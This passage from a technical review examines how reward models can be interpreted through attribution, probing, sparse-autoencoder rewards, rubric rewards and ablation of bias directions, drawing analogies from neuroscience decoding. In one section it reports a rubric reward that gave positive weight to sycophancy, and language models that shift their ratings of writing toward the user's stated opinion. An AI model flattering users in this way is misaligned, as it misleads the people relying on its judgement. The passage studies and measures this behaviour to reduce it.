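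| Kind of pair | Skywork depth | Skywork difference | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

Nadaf thinks the Skywork result is consistent with a single mechanism that assembles the preference near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its many objectives.

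I would be cautious about the ArmoRM figures.

Nadaf computed the ArmoRM depths with the average of the 19 objectives' vectors, but ArmoRM's real score weights the objectives differently for each prompt, so the depths don't describe how that score forms. The final differences are also tiny. Half of 0.02 is 0.01, which a small fluctuation in an early layer might reach by chance. The four depths rise in the same order as the final differences, from 0.64 for the smallest to 0.78 for the largest. We would expect this order if noise were triggering some of the early crossings, but four averages are too few to establish that it was.

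The Skywork depths vary much less, but they show only where the difference lines up with the head vector w. A network could compute by layer 10 that an answer is wrong, store this along a direction at right angles to w, and copy it onto w in layer 29. Nadaf's method would register almost nothing until layer 29. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) similarly argues that, in language models, no linear reading of the earlier state will detect an attention head's output if that output lines up with the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. A late depth is therefore poor evidence that the model evaluates a response late.

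Attribution by component also points to the end of the network. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the ten most frequent contributors were nearly the same for every kind of pair. Nadaf suggests that the model may use one mechanism for everything, but the last MLPs may also write a lot along w regardless of why one response is preferred. A list of top contributors that hardly changes between safety and correctness can't show whether safety or correctness decided a score. When Nadaf patched the same components, their effects also bore little relation to their contributions.

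### Dividing the score among tokens

A developer may care more about which words contributed to the score than about which layers did. Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players, can divide the score among tokens. The method adds tokens to an empty response one at a time, in some order, and credits each token with the change in the score from adding it. A token's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

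Suppose a response states the correct answer twice, in sentences A and B, and a hypothetical reward model gives 2 points if the answer appears at all. If we treat each sentence as one unit, whichever is added first gets 2 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets 1, and together they account for the whole score. Yet deleting either sentence alone would leave the score at 2. Applied to h2 and h3 in the toy model, the same calculation gives 0.55 to h2 and 0.45 to its backup, where the simple sum gave 1 and 0.

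Twenty tokens have about a million subsets, so researchers test a sample of them. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid selections of tokens, reran the reward model, and fitted a weighted sum that predicts the score from which tokens are present. They then used the weights as token-by-token rewards to train a language model. On one dataset of helpful conversations, the trained model beat the model it started from in 54% of comparisons, while a model trained on the undivided score did so in 49%. This is only limited evidence that the weights were accurate, because Koo and colleagues also prove that redistributing the score with any additive attribution leaves the best possible policy unchanged. So in principle, training on an inaccurate division would lead to the same policy, though more slowly.

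Integrated gradients, another common method, works on token embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network receives in place of words. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and adds up the gradient (how fast the score R changes with each number) along the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

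The credits add up to R(x) − R(x′), the difference between the actual score and the baseline's.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's credit more simply, as the drop in the score when a meaningless "null" token takes its place:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

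Here E is the list of embeddings, eᵢ is the token's embedding and e∅ is the null token's. The exact version takes an extra run of the model for every token. The approximation on the right assumes that the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, so all the credits can be computed from one forward and one backward pass. In the example of the repeated answer, replacing one whole sentence at a time would give A and B a credit of 0 each, whereas Shapley values gave them 1 each.

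### The choice of baseline

Each of these credits depends on the response used for comparison. In the toy model, length contributes 1 point compared with a response that has none of the three properties, but nothing compared with an incorrect response that is already long. Both answers are right. Text has no obvious zero to use as a default, so "length contributed 1 point" is incomplete without the comparison.

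Wu and colleagues tested several null tokens while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics. A process reward model scored each step of a solution, and they used the token credits to divide each step's score among its tokens. They then measured the trained model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
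| All zeros | 51.4% |
| Token that marks the end of a turn | 50.3% |

The step scores gave 50.6% without any division among tokens, so the worst choice of null token removed the benefit of dividing them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn token did badly because it signals that a response is complete, which is relevant to what the reward model judges. Replacing a word with it adds information instead of removing it. The zeros and the average are artificial inputs that did not appear in the reward model's training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) divides an AI judge's verdict among tokens by multiplying each token's gradient by its embedding, which amounts to Wu and colleagues' approximation with zeros as the null token.

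Wu and colleagues got their best result by using only the size of each token's credit and ignoring its sign, which shows whether the token raised or lowered the score. Keeping the signs reduced accuracy from 53.8% to 52.6%, possibly because the positive and negative credits within a step don't balance. These accuracies measure how useful the credits are for training, not how faithfully they describe the reward model.

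### Attributions that are really interventions

Sampled Shapley values and exact token replacement are interventions on the input, though researchers call them attributions, because both require running the model on altered inputs. Unlike the head-vector sum, they can support a causal claim such as "hiding this word lowers the score by 0.4".

Hiding a word to measure its effect on the score means scoring a damaged text. Removing "not" from "this is not safe" changes the meaning as well as the length, and a response with a padding token in the middle is unlike anything in the training data. Criteria such as correctness and length also apply to whole responses, so hiding one word rarely isolates them.

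A feature can get positive credit even when more of it would lower the score. Suppose a reward model's score depends only on length L, in hundreds of words, as 4L − L². The score peaks at 200 words. A response of 300 words scores 3, and length gets credit for all 3 points when the response is compared with an empty one. But adding another 100 words would lower the score to 0. At 400 words, length gets a credit of 0, even though the score is falling faster there than at 300 words.

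*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose credits add up to the difference in score from a baseline and which treat each term of a sum separately. For models as flexible as neural networks, the same credits are compatible with opposite behaviour near the input, so someone who sees only the credits can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether increasing a property raises the score.

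This is a worst-case result, so attributions of actual reward models may still do better than chance. But a user would need some further reason to trust them, such as knowing that the model is close to linear. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change matters and then running the model on many examples of it. For a reward model, that means editing the text and scoring it again.

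### Reward models built to be read

Other researchers build reward models that are sums from the start, so that nobody has to reconstruct the contributions afterwards. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama language model off at its middle layer, attached the encoder of a sparse autoencoder there, and gave each feature a weight. The score of their model, SARM, is

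$$r=\sum_i z_i\,w_i$$

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ its weight. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active on any response. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the remaining layers and the weights on Skywork's preference data. Since no layer or normalisation follows the features, the sum is exact.

This transparency didn't reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model, which has all its layers. In a smaller model with 28 layers, features from layer 14 scored 62.5 and features from layer 28 scored 62.9. Half the layers can therefore score responses about as well as all of them if they are trained for it, so the fact that the reward difference forms late in Skywork doesn't mean the task needs late layers.

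It is less clear what the features measure. GPT-4o named them from texts that activate them, and such labels can be wrong. Feature 60427, "ethical considerations", has a positive weight, but one of its example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Feature 13950, "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight, and its examples include a mild joke about three nationalities in a bar. The weights show exactly how much these features add or subtract, but a developer who relied on the names might conclude that SARM rewards ethics when part of what it rewards is a polite closing line. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

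They also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. Under the formula, the edit can't affect a response on which the feature is inactive, so the result is mainly good evidence that the feature is selectively active on preferred responses to safety prompts. It doesn't show that making a response safer would raise its score by the same amount, because rewriting the text would change other features too.

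In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) avoid unnamed features by writing each term of the reward in words. They turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, and used the 89 that varied most in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. A language model grades each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. To set the weights, they have the same model rank responses by how well they match the constitution, then fit the weights statistically to best predict those rankings.

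The weight on sycophancy (bending a judgement towards what the user wants to hear) was positive with Gemma 3 12B as the language model, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero with Qwen3 14B and negative with GPT-OSS 20B. The developers could see the positive weight in the list and change it, whereas the problem might have been hidden in an ordinary reward model.

The positive weight shows that this reward increases with the sycophancy grade when the other 88 grades stay the same. But the fit only finds weights that predict Gemma's rankings, so the sycophancy grade could be a proxy for some good quality that the other items don't measure, and the weight doesn't establish that Gemma prefers sycophancy itself.

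The meaning of the weight also depends on how the grader measures sycophancy. In the first version of the item, the grader looked for signs such as praise, but praise may be deserved. Gaebler and colleagues therefore rewrote it so that the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response, and checks whether the judgement has changed. Both versions have the same label, but penalising what the first one measured could have taught a model to withhold deserved praise.

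They then trained language models on the responses that scored highest under various penalties for sycophancy. They tested each model by having it rate the same piece of writing after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings, including for types of writing not in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader makes mistakes. If it gives the more sycophantic of two responses the lower sycophancy grade, even a very large penalty favours that response.

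## If a property can be read from the activations, does the model use it?

Unlike attribution, which starts from the score, probing starts from a property that the researcher chooses and tests whether the activations carry information about it. In the toy model, a probe for correctness could read h1 and a probe for agreement could read h4. Both would be 100% accurate, although agreement has no effect on the score.

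### How researchers fit and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 20 of a reward model carries information about correctness. They collect a few thousand responses and label each one correct or incorrect. They run the reward model on each response, without changing its weights, and save the final token's hidden state h at layer 20. Then they fit a linear probe, usually by logistic regression, choosing weights v and a constant c to make v·h + c positive for correct responses and negative for incorrect ones. They measure the probe's accuracy on held-out responses, preferably to different prompts, so that it can't succeed by recognising the prompt. This accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if 87% of the responses are correct, a probe that always predicts "correct" will be 87% accurate.

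A simpler method is to subtract the average hidden state of the incorrect responses from that of the correct ones. This difference of means is also a direction, but it can differ a lot from the trained classifier's weights.

For example, suppose that 80% of the agreeing responses in a dataset are correct, compared with 20% of the disagreeing ones, and that length is unrelated to both. In the toy model, the average of h1 differs by 0.6 between the two groups and the average of h4 by 1, so the difference-of-means direction for agreement is (0.6, 0, 0, 1). A trained classifier can identify agreement from h4 alone, so it would learn the direction (0, 0, 0, 1). The difference-of-means direction also includes correctness because the agreeing responses in the dataset are more often correct. A researcher who multiplied this direction by the weights in the score formula would get 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and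 might wrongly conclude that the model rewards agreement.

### Large weights where there is no signal

Trained classifiers can mislead in a different way. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two electrodes. The first records a brain signal s plus a strong distractor d, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor:

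$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

If s is 1 and d is 5, the electrodes read 6 and 5. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s exactly, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). The second electrode gets as much weight as the first, although it contains no signal. The weights show only one thing about the signal, which is that at least one of the electrodes picks it up.

A linear classifier can even give the larger weight to an electrode that carries no signal. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second channel helps to cancel the noise in the first.

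To find out where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an activation pattern. For a single decoder, this amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. If s and d are independent, with variances of 1 and 9, the two electrodes give

$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 9\\ 9 & 9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which correctly puts the signal in the first electrode alone. The difference of means points the same way. The weights are the right thing to use for extracting a signal, and the pattern is the right thing to use for locating it.

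The same caution applies to a probe on a reward model. If a probe for length puts a large weight on entry 2,051 of the hidden state, that does not make the entry a "length neuron", since the weight may serve to cancel something other than length.

It also applies to the head vector, which is itself a linear decoder trained to predict preferences. Suppose one entry of the final state holds correctness plus length, another holds length alone, and the head weights them (1, −1). The score then equals correctness. A response with a correctness of 1 and a length of 3 has the state (4, 3), so the two entries contribute 4 and −3 to its score. Making the response longer raises both entries equally and doesn't change the score, but a researcher who knew that the second entry tracks length might conclude from the −3 that the model penalises length.

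Comparing a length probe with the head vector produces the same mistake. The probe's weights would be (0, 1), and their dot product with the head vector is −1. The pattern for length is (1, 1), which gives the correct dot product of 0. To compare a property with the head vector, a researcher should therefore use the pattern, fitted on data in which the property varies independently of others. If the properties vary together, the pattern will also include the others, as the difference of means for agreement did.

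The head vector differs from a decoder of brain activity in that the model computes with it. Raising the second entry alone by 1 would lower the score by 1. This causal claim about the entry is true, but changing the length never alters that entry alone.

### Which causal conclusions the two kinds of model allow

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) turns such examples into general rules. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition. A feature of the activity is relevant in an encoding model if it varies with the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from all the features together, and a feature is relevant in a decoding model if the prediction gets worse without it.

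When experimenters assign stimuli at random, brain activity can't have caused the stimulus, and no hidden factor can have caused both. A feature is then relevant to an encoding model if and only if the stimulus affects it, directly or through other features. Relevance to a decoding model doesn't establish whether the stimulus affects a feature. A feature that the stimulus doesn't affect is still relevant to decoding if it and the stimulus both affect another feature, as with the heartbeat electrode. And if the stimulus affects one feature, which then affects another, the later feature may be irrelevant to decoding because the earlier one already contains everything it could add.

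The rules change when the activity comes before the condition, as when researchers relate brain activity to a movement that follows it. Researchers can't assign the movement at random, so neither kind of model supports an unambiguous causal conclusion on its own. Fitting both to the same data can help. Weichwald and colleagues told people either to rest or to plan a reaching movement, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. Comparing the two models suggested that the instruction affected rhythms over sensorimotor or visual areas directly, and rhythms in higher areas only through other brain activity.

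If a researcher lengthens a random half of the responses given to a reward model and certain activations change, the researcher can conclude that the lengthening changed them. Most probing datasets consist of unedited responses, so an activation that correlates with length may really respond to thoroughness. Even the randomised experiment tests only whether the text affects the activations, not whether those activations affect the score.

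The rules also assume that causal effects never cancel exactly, which is risky in a trained network. In the example with weights (1, −1), length affects the score through both entries, and the two effects cancel. If length and correctness are independent in the data, the second entry has no correlation with the score, even though the head uses it to compute every score. Training would favour such a cancellation whenever length didn't help to predict preferences.

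### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists have treated successful decoding as strong evidence of what a brain region represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. Defenders of the dictum reason that a neuron adds up weighted inputs much as a linear classifier does, so if the classifier can extract information, the next stage of the brain can too.

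Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their best evidence comes from motion perception. Most cells in an area called V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one brain-imaging study, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that V1 is the more specialized for motion.

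A linear probe gives stronger evidence of use when it reads a reward model's final hidden state, because the reward head is also linear. The head could use any property the probe finds there, but it computes only one weighted sum. In a state of 4,096 numbers, responses can therefore differ along 4,095 independent directions without any difference in score.

Neuroscientists have tried to test whether the brain uses decodable information by relating it to behaviour. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) used brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. They trained classifiers on small patches of the scans to tell, for example, animate objects from inanimate ones. Other people sorted the same pictures as fast as they could. If the brain uses something like the classifier's boundary, people should be quicker to sort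 pictures that fall far from it. In the first of the two datasets, animacy was decodable around 11,745 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), but distance from the boundary predicted reaction times to animate objects at only 6,410 of them. It did not predict reaction times to inanimate objects at any voxel. The distinction between humans and animals was decodable at 4,863 voxels, none of which showed a link to reaction times.

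Grootswagers and colleagues point out that the brain may still use the remaining voxels, either by reading them out in another way or for another task. Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, found evidence for the second possibility. They scanned 29 people looking at photographs of scenes, and could decode the kind of scene from all three visual regions they examined, though only two were linked to reaction times. When they searched voxel by voxel, they found little overlap between the places that predicted how fast people told natural scenes from man-made ones and the places that predicted how fast they recognised, say, a beach. Only 13% of the first set and 2% of the second were common to both tasks.

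A similar test for a reward model would check whether a probe's output predicts the score. It would be easy to run, but it would still be correlational, a weakness Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge in their own test. In the dataset where agreement correlates with correctness, the toy model scores agreeing responses 1.2 points higher on average, so h4 predicts the score even though it doesn't affect it.

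### Controls from research on language models

Researchers who probed language models for grammar had encountered these problems some years earlier, and they also worried that a probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label, and small neural networks did this well. When such a probe predicts a real property accurately, such as part of speech, its accuracy may therefore reflect its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang recommended reporting how far accuracy on the real task exceeds accuracy on the control. This gap was generally larger for linear probes, which is a reason to prefer them.

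Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes only what its task requires. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still recover the property, and much of it came from word embeddings that the models had inherited from earlier training. A probe on a reward model may also find information left over from the original language model, so fitting the same probe to that model is a useful control. If the accuracy is the same, the probe gives no evidence that reward training added the information, though the reward model may still have learned to use it.

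Neither control directly tests whether the model uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested this by fitting a linear probe for a grammatical property, removing the probe's direction from the activations, and repeating both steps until no linear probe could find the property. They then measured how much worse the model had become at predicting words, and compared that with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. As Hu and colleagues note in their review, a probe's accuracy did not necessarily track how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Researchers can do the same to a reward model by removing a probe's direction and measuring how much the score changes.

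### MRMBench

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned probing into a benchmark for reward models called MRMBench. It has six tasks, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they fit a linear classifier to the final hidden state using 9,800 to 14,700 labelled responses, and test it on about 1,000 others. The easy version has two labels per property, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

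GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best of the 16 models in the main comparison, averaged 79.6% on the easy version. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models effectively capture human preferences, but that none is best at everything. The table compares this model's results with those of a much smaller one, RM-Gemma-2B, and with the share of the training data in the larger class.

| Property | Larger class in training data | RM-Gemma-2B | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
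|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53% | 54.5% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 58% | 71.7% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 60% | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 68% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 87% | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 75% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

RM-Gemma-2B's accuracies look very much like the result of constant guessing on test data that is less evenly split than the training data. Its harmlessness accuracy is 54.5% on the easy version and 45.5% on the hard one. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the probe had labelled every response harmful in one version and harmless in the other. Five of the 16 models also score exactly 90.9% on complexity. If a constant guess would score 90.9%, the best model's 91.1% is no evidence that it represents complexity. The best model's lead over RM-Gemma-2B comes almost entirely from harmlessness, where the probe clearly found a signal.

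Huo and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for training. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and then used each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. For every property, the reward model's probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained language model's answers beat the original's. For overall quality the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench and 0.78 for RM-Bench, two benchmarks that test whether a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly.

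This result is useful for anyone who needs a quick way to choose between reward models, although it comes from only ten models. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.4 to 0.8 for the value of 0.34, and about 0.6 to 0.97 for the value of 0.89. The result is much weaker evidence about what the reward models use. The ten differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and more data probably improves both the hidden states and the scores. Probe accuracy could then predict success even if the scores did not depend on the information that the probes found.

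They also tried to identify which properties a particular score relies on. They averaged the hidden states for each label, measured how far a new response's state was from each average, and took a smaller distance to mean that the score relied more on that property. For instance, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb was close to the averages for harmlessness. But this distance weights every direction in the hidden state equally, including those that don't affect the score. In the toy model, a difference in agreement moves the state as far as a difference in correctness. A small distance shows that the response resembles the labelled ones, and inferring from this that the score relies on the property is again reverse inference.

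The distances were still useful for choosing which responses to discard during training. When Huo and colleagues discarded those that lay far from all the averages, the resulting language model won 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.4% without discarding and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. This is probably because a large distance marks an unfamiliar response, whose score is less reliable whatever the score depends on.

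### When a probe fails

Reward models presumably have some information about verbosity, yet the MRMBench probes barely beat a constant guess on it, if at all. The probes may have had too little training. Each made one pass through its data at a low learning rate in batches of 128, which is about 115 updates for verbosity. The labels were also ratings of verbosity, which is not the same as length. Ritchie and colleagues describe a similar failure in monkeys. Recordings from single neurons show that certain brain areas strongly represent the identity of a face, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of the same areas.

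Activations can also contain information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose a reward model favours long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones. An early layer might represent length and difficulty in two separate units, each 0 or 1. No weighted sum of the two separates suitable lengths from unsuitable ones, and if all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression will do no better than chance. A later layer can still combine the units, and the score can depend on the result.

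A probe's failure at the final hidden state is more informative, because the head vector is a linear probe of that state. Suppose a researcher gives some property to a randomly chosen half of the responses in a test set. If the property changes the average score, some cut-off on the score must separate the two halves better than chance, and a well-trained linear probe should do at least as well. If such a probe does no better than chance despite plenty of data, the property probably has little or no average effect on the score for those responses. The effect could still be too small to notice. If the property added 0.1 to scores with a standard deviation of 5, the head vector would separate the halves with only 50.4% accuracy. The property could also raise scores for some prompts and lower them for others.

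A successful probe shows only that the property is linearly readable at that layer, for responses like those in the test. A developer can use the probe to flag responses with that property or to choose a direction whose effect on the score is worth testing.

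## What does removing or adding a component or direction show?

In the toy model, a probe can detect agreement with the user as easily as correctness, but deleting the two units separately has different effects. Deleting h1 lowers the preferred response's score from 3 to 1, while deleting h4 leaves it at 3. Neuroscientists have relied on this kind of evidence for well over a century, first from patients with brain injuries and later from animals with surgical lesions, and have found several ways it can mislead.

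### Lesions as a check on activity

In delay eyeblink conditioning, a rabbit hears a tone and, before the tone stops, feels a puff of air on one eye. After many repetitions, it blinks before the puff arrives. As it learns, neurons in its hippocampus fire more and more during the tone, in a pattern that closely follows the blink. Rabbits without a hippocampus learn the task about as well as healthy ones, while rabbits with damage to a small region of the cerebellum don't learn it. The recordings alone might therefore suggest that the hippocampus stores an association that rabbits can learn without it. But if a short silence separates the tone from the puff, rabbits without a hippocampus learn poorly. A lesion result holds for the task that researchers tested, just as an ablation result in a reward model holds for the responses that they tested.

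Rorden and Karnath (2004), in *Using human brain lesions to infer function*, argued that brain scanners had not made lesion studies obsolete, because the two methods have different weaknesses. A scan can pick up every region that becomes active during a task, including regions the task doesn't need. A lesion study can identify which regions are necessary, but a stroke destroys whatever one blood vessel supplies, and the patient may partly recover before anyone tests them. Siddiqi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal mapping of human brain function*, describe a return to lesions and brain stimulation after decades dominated by imaging, and propose rating studies on a continuum of causal strength.

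Stimulation is the opposite of lesioning because it adds activity. Hu and colleagues note that both methods have shown that face-selective neurons help produce face perception, but that this leaves open what the neurons compute.

### How the rest of the system responds

The effect of removing a part also depends on how the rest of the system responds. The response can exaggerate the part's role, as in the zebra finches described earlier (Otchy et al., 2015), or hide it, as in the mice planning a movement.

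Ablating part of a reward model is more like suddenly silencing the birds' song region than permanently damaging it. The weights stay fixed, so the network can't recover over days as the birds did after permanent damage, and later layers may receive inputs unlike any in training. But a network can compensate within a single run if it already has a backup. Rushing and Nanda reported in 2024 that when they ablated attention heads in language models, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. They called this self-repair. The normalisation step can have a similar effect without any backup because it rescales whatever remains, as in the earlier two-component example.

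The toy model has a backup by design. Its score is 2h1 + max(h2, h3), where h2 is 1 and h3 is 0.9 on a long response. Removing h2 lowers the score by 0.1, because h3 takes over, and removing h3 changes nothing. Removing both lowers it by 1. Someone who removed one unit at a time and added up the losses would conclude that length adds 0.1 to the score, a tenth of its real effect. Removing parts in groups can reveal backups, but there are many groups to test. A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayers, which form 2,016 pairs, and a backup may involve three or more sublayers.

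### What to put in the gap

A network needs a value for every activation, so "removing" an activation means replacing its value with another. Researchers commonly use one of three replacements.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. If a unit normally varies between 5 and 6, zero is far outside the range that later layers have learned to handle, and some of the effect may come from that. Nadaf warns that zero ablation puts the network in an unnatural state by construction. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over many responses, which removes its variation and keeps its usual level. The average may be unnatural too, since a unit that is always 0 or 1 is never 0.5. Resampled ablation copies the activation from another response, chosen at random, and averages the result over many such choices. Each copied value is one that really occurs, although it may clash with the rest of the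 response. (If the researcher picks the other response deliberately, this becomes patching.)

The table shows how many points the toy model's preferred response loses under each method, assuming that half of all responses are long and that the resampled values of h2 and h3 come from the same response.

| Replacement | Remove h2 | Remove h3 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
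| Mean | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resampled | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column differs because the methods use different comparisons. Zero is the value for a short response, so zero ablation gives the full effect of length. The other two methods compare a long response with typical responses, half of which are long. The choice of replacement affects the result, just as the choice of baseline does in attribution.

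### Removing directions from five reward models

The most thorough ablation study of reward models' biases so far is by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They tested three models from Skywork's second generation, built on Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (8 billion and 0.6 billion), a Llama model from the research institute AllenAI, and an older model built on DeBERTa. For each bias they wrote pairs of responses that differ in one property and took the difference of means of the final hidden states, scaled to a length of 1, as the direction p. They then removed p from the state of every new response:

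$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, which they used in all experiments but one, nothing is left along p.

For length, they used school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution of about 170 words and an incorrect one of about 180, then expanded the correct one to about 480 words. The direction is the average difference between the long and short correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

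| Model | Short correct: original | Short correct: p removed | Long correct: original | Long correct: p removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The original DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when it was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell 25 points when the correct solution got longer. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers had curated the training data to eliminate a preference for verbose responses, and apparently overcorrected.

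The columns for the original models already show that expanding a solution changes its chances of winning. The ablation estimates how much of this effect passes through one direction. In the DeBERTa model, nearly all of it did. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between short and long solutions shrank only from 7.5 points to 5.5, so most of the effect did not pass through the ablated direction.

They then applied the same directions to RewardBench 2. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between response length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues had expected a rise, since this model penalised length in the mathematics test and the edit removed the penalty. But on RewardBench 2 its scores already rose with length before the edit, perhaps because longer responses there are often better. A correlation with length therefore can't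 show by itself whether an edit has removed a length bias.

When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and the sizes of the scores changed much more. Removing the uncertainty direction from one Skywork model cut the average score difference between preferred and dispreferred responses from 20.2 to 5.2, although accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the three Skywork models. Fein and colleagues think a narrower difference is consistent with the removal of spurious influences. It is equally consistent with the removal of a direction the model relied on heavily to judge quality, as long as other directions ranked most responses the same way.

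The uncertainty direction came from pairs of answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the edit, correct answers beat direct incorrect answers 22.6 percentage points less often on average when they opened with these words. After the edit, the reduction was close to zero in every model. The edit also had roughly the intended effect on ordinary responses. In 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where it changed the winner, the language model GPT-5.1 rated the new winners 3.3 out of 10 on average for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the old ones.

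In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model prefers confident wording only when the answer is right. They attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, noted which label scored highest, and correlated this with whether the model had picked the correct answer. They also varied the strength of the removal.

| Model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
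|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in one model and cut it by more than half in the other two. The directions seem to mix a biased preference for confidence in any answer with a useful preference for confidence in correct answers. The proportions differ between models, so no single intervention strength works for all of them.

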